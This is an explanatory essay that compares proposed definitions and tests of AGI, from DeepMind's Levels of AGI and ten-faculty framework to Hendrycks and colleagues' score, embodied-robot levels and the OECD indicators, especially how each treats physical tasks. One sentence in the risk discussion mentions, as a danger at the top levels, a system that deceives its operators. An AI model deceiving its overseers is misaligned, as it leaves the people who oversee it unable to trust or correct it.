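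*Unsocial Intelligence* argues that choosing the tasks for a definition of AGI also means choosing what to value. Leaving out physical tasks, for instance, favors mental over physical work and could influence which systems companies build. The paper calls this an "unexplained choice", which goes too far, since Morris and colleagues do give reasons, even if they are weak. The critique is more persuasive when it asks whom the framework is meant to be useful to, since different uses may need different vocabularies.

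A model's overall level could give false reassurance about its risks. Morris and colleagues expect the risks below Expert AGI to come mostly from how people use AI, including misuse. They associate Expert AGI with job losses, and the top two levels with the most extreme dangers, such as a system that deceives its operators. But a model can be Emerging at most tasks and still be very good at a dangerous one, and someone assessing its risks needs to know about that skill. Publishing the model's full mixture of levels, as Morris and colleagues advise, is therefore more useful for risk assessment than the overall rating.

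*Unsocial Intelligence* also questions the comparison with self-driving cars. It cites Hopkins and Schwanen, who argued that the SAE levels look like neutral technical terms but promote one vision of the future of transport, in which cars drive themselves. Levels of AGI could similarly suggest that everyone ought to pursue the higher ones. Morris and colleagues partly guard against this by pointing out that people may prefer less autonomy even when more is available, but they don't consider whether people might also prefer narrower systems.

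*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should pursue many specific goals instead of AGI. It credits the 2023 *Levels of AGI* paper with examining disagreements about AGI openly, where many others write as if everyone agreed. But it also warns of "generality debt", in which researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The missing list of tasks in *Levels of AGI* looks like a debt of this kind. Morris and colleagues had good reasons to leave the list to others, but until somebody writes it, people can agree on the matrix and still disagree about almost every rating in the general column.

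### Leading systems in late 2026

This has become a practical problem because AI has improved so much at the tasks in the paper's examples. In 2023, mathematics was one of ChatGPT's weak subjects and "simple coding" one of its strengths. *From AGI to ASI* reports that by 2026 AI systems had solved a problem about the equations of fluid flow, produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Few skilled mathematicians or programmers could match this.

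Even so, *From AGI to ASI* describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough" to count as AGI, by which it means Competent AGI. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both this paper and the 2023 one. By that standard, the best systems of 2026 are still Emerging AGI, the same rating as ChatGPT in 2023, though the level's description, "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human", now fits them badly. A system can improve enormously at many tasks and keep the same overall rating if it remains weak at enough others.

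The 2023 paper didn't set the share of cognitive tasks a system must perform well enough to count as Competent AGI. If a simple majority is enough, there is a good case that the leading systems already qualify, but if the share is closer to 95%, a fairly short list of weaknesses would keep them at Level 1.

DeepMind's leaders describe AGI as still to come. In September, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company considered AGI close and had set up an institute to study what comes next. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Hassabis, who runs the company, expected human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities within two to three years.

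In a 2025 interview, Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%. He defined it as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). Full AGI, which he expected three to six years later, would cover the whole range of human cognition, including inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies.

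Legg's minimal AGI and the matrix's Competent AGI have different standards. Minimal AGI is based on what most people typically do, while Competent AGI is based on the median adult who has the relevant skill. *From AGI to ASI* blurs this difference when it treats "median human-level" as equivalent to Competent AGI. The median human can't translate Welsh, so a system that knows no Welsh could match the median human at translating it, but not the median adult who has that skill.

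Minimal AGI may not come before Competent AGI, even though it seems to require less, because AI systems don't acquire skills in the same order as people. A model might outperform most professional translators and programmers and still fail at an ordinary task that nearly everyone finds easy, such as keeping track of a long conversation among friends. If the test contained many specialized tasks and few ordinary ones, that model could qualify as a Competent AGI before it qualified as a minimal one.

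The human standard can also change. *From AGI to ASI* points out that people become more capable as their technology improves. Morris and colleagues left open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI, and a programmer with an AI assistant is much harder to beat than the same programmer without one. *From AGI to ASI* therefore ties AGI to roughly the median performance of individuals today. It sets a higher bar for superintelligence than the matrix does, requiring a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

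## How later definitions and tests of AGI treat the body

Morris and colleagues left it to others to choose the tasks for a test of AGI. Several groups have since drawn up lists, but the groups disagree about whether a system should lose marks for having no body. DeepMind's own list is the hardest to interpret because it counts control of a body as a cognitive ability.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

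In March 2026 Ryan Burnell and twelve coauthors at Google DeepMind, including Morris and Legg, published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. Burnell's team expects a system that is very weak in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

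The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, ideally private ones that no developer could have trained it on. They then give the same tasks to people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they plot a profile showing what percentage of the people the system outperformed on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it. The paper doesn't specify which profile would count as AGI.

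The sample consists of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high school diploma, chosen to represent the population. "Levels of AGI" set a stricter standard in 2023 by comparing systems with adults who already have the skill. A mediocre programmer would beat most of the new sample, since few adults can program at all, but would lose to the median professional. The change helps a system much less with movement, because nearly every adult has had decades of practice at opening doors and fastening buttons.

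### Is motor control now a cognitive ability?

An appendix to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* breaks each faculty into smaller abilities. Under generation, it lists motor control, "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators" (the parts that move a robot's joints), alongside computer control and tool use. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, whose definition made tilting a coffee pot a physical task rather than a cognitive one. Burnell and colleagues also separate choosing an action from carrying it out, but they put carrying it out under generation, so tilting the pot now belongs to a cognitive faculty.

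They also write that a system lagging behind people in any faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". Taken literally, this could reverse the 2023 exclusion of physical tasks, since a program without a body has no motor control to test. But motor control is only part of a faculty, and they leave open how to combine the parts into a score.

Suppose testers score six kinds of output from 0 to 10: writing, code, speech, motor control, computer control and tool use. A typical adult gets 1 for code and 8 for everything else, for a total of 41. A program without a body gets 0 for motor control and 9 for everything else, so it wins with 45. If the testers count motor control twice, the adult wins by 49 to 45. Tool use covers external objects as well as software, so the program might also lose marks there if the test involved a screwdriver.

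Burnell and colleagues are more lenient about the senses. They note that touch, smell and a sense of temperature could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking, but they don't cover these senses in detail because their importance for intelligence is unclear. They add in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, but they make no such allowance for kinds of output. This may be an oversight, since it would be odd to excuse a system for lacking touch but fail it for being unable to lift things.

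*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* doesn't mention the 2023 exclusion or explain how motor control fits with it. Google's announcement of the paper doesn't clarify this either, since it shortens this part of the list to "actions". The announcement also launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties most in need of them: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Generation, the faculty that includes motor control, wasn't among the five, so tests of motor control had no track of their own.

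In September the DeepMind Institute, which Legg co-directs, defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, Constantin reported. This definition doesn't settle whether AGI must be able to do physical tasks, because the brain also controls the body, and people can disagree about whether that control is cognitive.

The new framework therefore leaves it unclear whether the exclusion still holds. An entry in an appendix is weak evidence that Morris and Legg have abandoned a principle that had its own heading in 2023, especially as DeepMind's researchers elsewhere still define AGI by cognitive tasks. The entry may be there because the list draws on research on people, who can't speak or type without moving. The human sample also counts against reading the entry literally, because a representative group of adults would include some with severe paralysis, who would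 do badly at motor control without being any less intelligent.

Testers could get around the problem with a simulated body. A program that steers a virtual hand has shown some motor control without a robot, so such a test would be consistent with the main point of the 2023 principle. The paper doesn't propose this, though its wording doesn't rule it out.

A real robot would raise a further difficulty, because Burnell and colleagues want to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, and not only the model inside it. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the rest of the system. The effect can be large even without a robot. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar environments, with the standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning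 from one request to the next. Connecting a model to a better robot could likewise improve its profile without the model learning anything.

### A score that leaves out motor skills

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is much clearer about the body. It defines AGI as an AI that thinks with at least the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it adapts tests based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The tests cover ten domains worth ten points each, and a score of 100% means AGI.

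| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left motor skills and touch out of their AGI test because they wanted to test the mind itself and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". GPT-5 therefore lost no marks for being unable to cook. Gary Marcus, a coauthor, had included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen among the tasks for his AGI bet three years earlier. The two positions are consistent, because a program could have won the bet without cooking.

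This is a better reason than the 2023 paper's remark that robots were behind, because it would still apply if robots caught up. But it treats physical skill as mostly a matter of hardware. If a person can fold a shirt by operating a robot's hands remotely and an AI can't do it with the same hands, the AI lacks the ability to control them, which could reasonably be called a mental ability.

The exclusion isn't quite complete. One of the speed tests measures how quickly and accurately a system moves a pointer, for example by drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. This is a physical task for a person, but a program can send the pointer's coordinates directly. The test is worth one point out of 100, which neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned. The tests also cover some knowledge of cooking, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

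Leaving out physical skills matters most for systems near the top of the scale in "A Definition of AGI". If the test had an eleventh domain for physical skills, weighted the same as the others, a score of zero there would lower GPT-5's total only from 57% to about 52%. A program with full marks in the existing ten domains but none in the eleventh would score about 91% and would not qualify as AGI.

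Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score alone. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, a kind of amnesia that would limit much of what it could do. They recommend publishing the scores for each domain, much as Morris and colleagues recommended publishing a model's mixture of levels.

They also use the term "Replacement AI" for AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, which would make human labor economically obsolete. Unlike AGI, Replacement AI has to do physical tasks. With two terms, someone can say that AGI has arrived without implying that plumbers will soon lose their jobs.

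The 57% score is now out of date. In August 2026 the project page by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had released much stronger models since GPT-5. The definition describes tasks instead of giving a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model, but two graders may reach different totals.

### Separate scales for robots

Some researchers want to grade machines that do have bodies. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, note that others see a body either as a route to AGI or as part of its definition. They don't try to settle this and instead define "embodied AGI", which interacts as people do and performs varied, open-ended tasks in the real world as well as a human. Like the 2023 paper, they borrowed the idea of levels from self-driving cars. They also compared each level with a stage in the development of language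 models:

| Level | What the robot can do | Comparison with language models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One task, such as grasping objects | Translation from Chinese to English |
| 2 | Tasks made up of simpler steps, such as grasping and then cutting | Translation between many languages |
| 3 | Many kinds of task, but not reliably new ones | General models such as GPT-3 |
| 4 | A broad range of tasks it has never seen | Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 |
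| 5 | Almost anything people need in daily life | "Textual AGI", which was still emerging |

In May 2025 Wang and Sun placed the best robots between Levels 1 and 2. One system, GraspVLA, could grasp objects in unfamiliar lighting and against new backgrounds, but it could do no other task. Another, Helix, came close to Level 2 because it could break down a complex instruction and do the steps itself or with a second robot. By the same rough comparison, language models had already reached the equivalent of Level 4.

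A chatbot gets no level on Wang and Sun's scale, however capable it is, because even Level 1 requires a working robot. Physical skill isn't enough for the higher levels, since Wang and Sun also grade a robot's senses, its reaction speed, how well it copes with new tasks and how humanlike its cognition is. A Level 5 robot needs self-awareness and an understanding of its relationships with people. Self-awareness is difficult to test, and "Levels of AGI" (2023) avoided such requirements by defining AGI through what a system can do.

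The phrase "textual AGI" suggests Wang and Sun accept that a program without a body could be some kind of AGI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction by calling its long-term goal "Physical AGI". Both terms are compatible with the 2023 paper's exclusion of physical tasks, since the extra adjective would be unnecessary if every AGI had to handle such tasks.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, rates robots on separate scales in its AI Capability Indicators, which it published in a trial version. The indicators compare AI with human skills on nine scales from 1 to 5, with no overall score and no threshold for AGI. Seven of the scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition, knowledge and vision. The other two are for robots and cover manipulation and robotic intelligence. The OECD put the best robots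 at Level 2 on both.

At Level 2 of the manipulation scale, a robot can pick up toy blocks and put them in a container. Setting a table is Level 3, unloading a dishwasher is Level 4, and helping a person dress is Level 5. The robotic intelligence scale covers how well a machine combines movement with perception, planning and social skills. A cooking robot that chooses its ingredients from whatever is available would be at Level 4 on it. This is the closest example in the indicators to Marcus's kitchen task.

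Cooking also appears on the metacognition scale, but at Level 1. In that example, a robot has to make vichyssoise, a cold soup that normally contains cream, for guests who can't digest lactose, and tell the user how long it will take. The same dinner can be easy on the metacognition scale, which measures how difficult it is for the robot to judge what it can do, but very hard on the robotic scale, which also includes the cooking itself.

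A chatbot has no rating on the two robotic scales, but lacking a body can still lower its rating for social interaction, where the OECD treats having a body as part of full human ability. The OECD gave ChatGPT 4o a Level 2, partly because it had no body, although its memory for social information was good. Sony's robot dog AIBO also got a Level 2. It had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems. A body helps with some tasks at the higher levels, such as attracting a waiter's attention, but lowering a rating for lacking one seems harder to justify when people talk to their friends mainly by text message.

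### Comparing the proposals

The choice of definition matters more now that prominent people are announcing AGI. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that "AGI has arrived" without defining the term. The AGI Society responded by comparing the model with a long list of proposed tests, including Wozniak's coffee test, and pointed out that no test is generally accepted.

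Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined a similar claim, that AI had become AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or efficient learning did not, and economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are open to challenge. But the exercise shows why a percentage from one proposal can't be converted into a level from another. They differ in the tasks, in the people they use for comparison, and in how they treat the body:

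| Proposal | What it tests | Compared with whom | Do physical tasks count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones | Adults who have the relevant skill | No |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026 | Ten cognitive faculties | A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education | Unclear: the list includes motor control but gives it no fixed weight |
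| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Ten cognitive domains | A well-educated adult | No, apart from one point for moving a pointer |
| Wang and Sun, 2025 | Robots' range of tasks, senses, reaction speed and humanlike cognition | Human-level proficiency, without a defined sample | Yes, at every level |
| OECD indicators | Nine separate abilities | Written descriptions of human skills | Yes, on two scales; having a body also counts toward social interaction |
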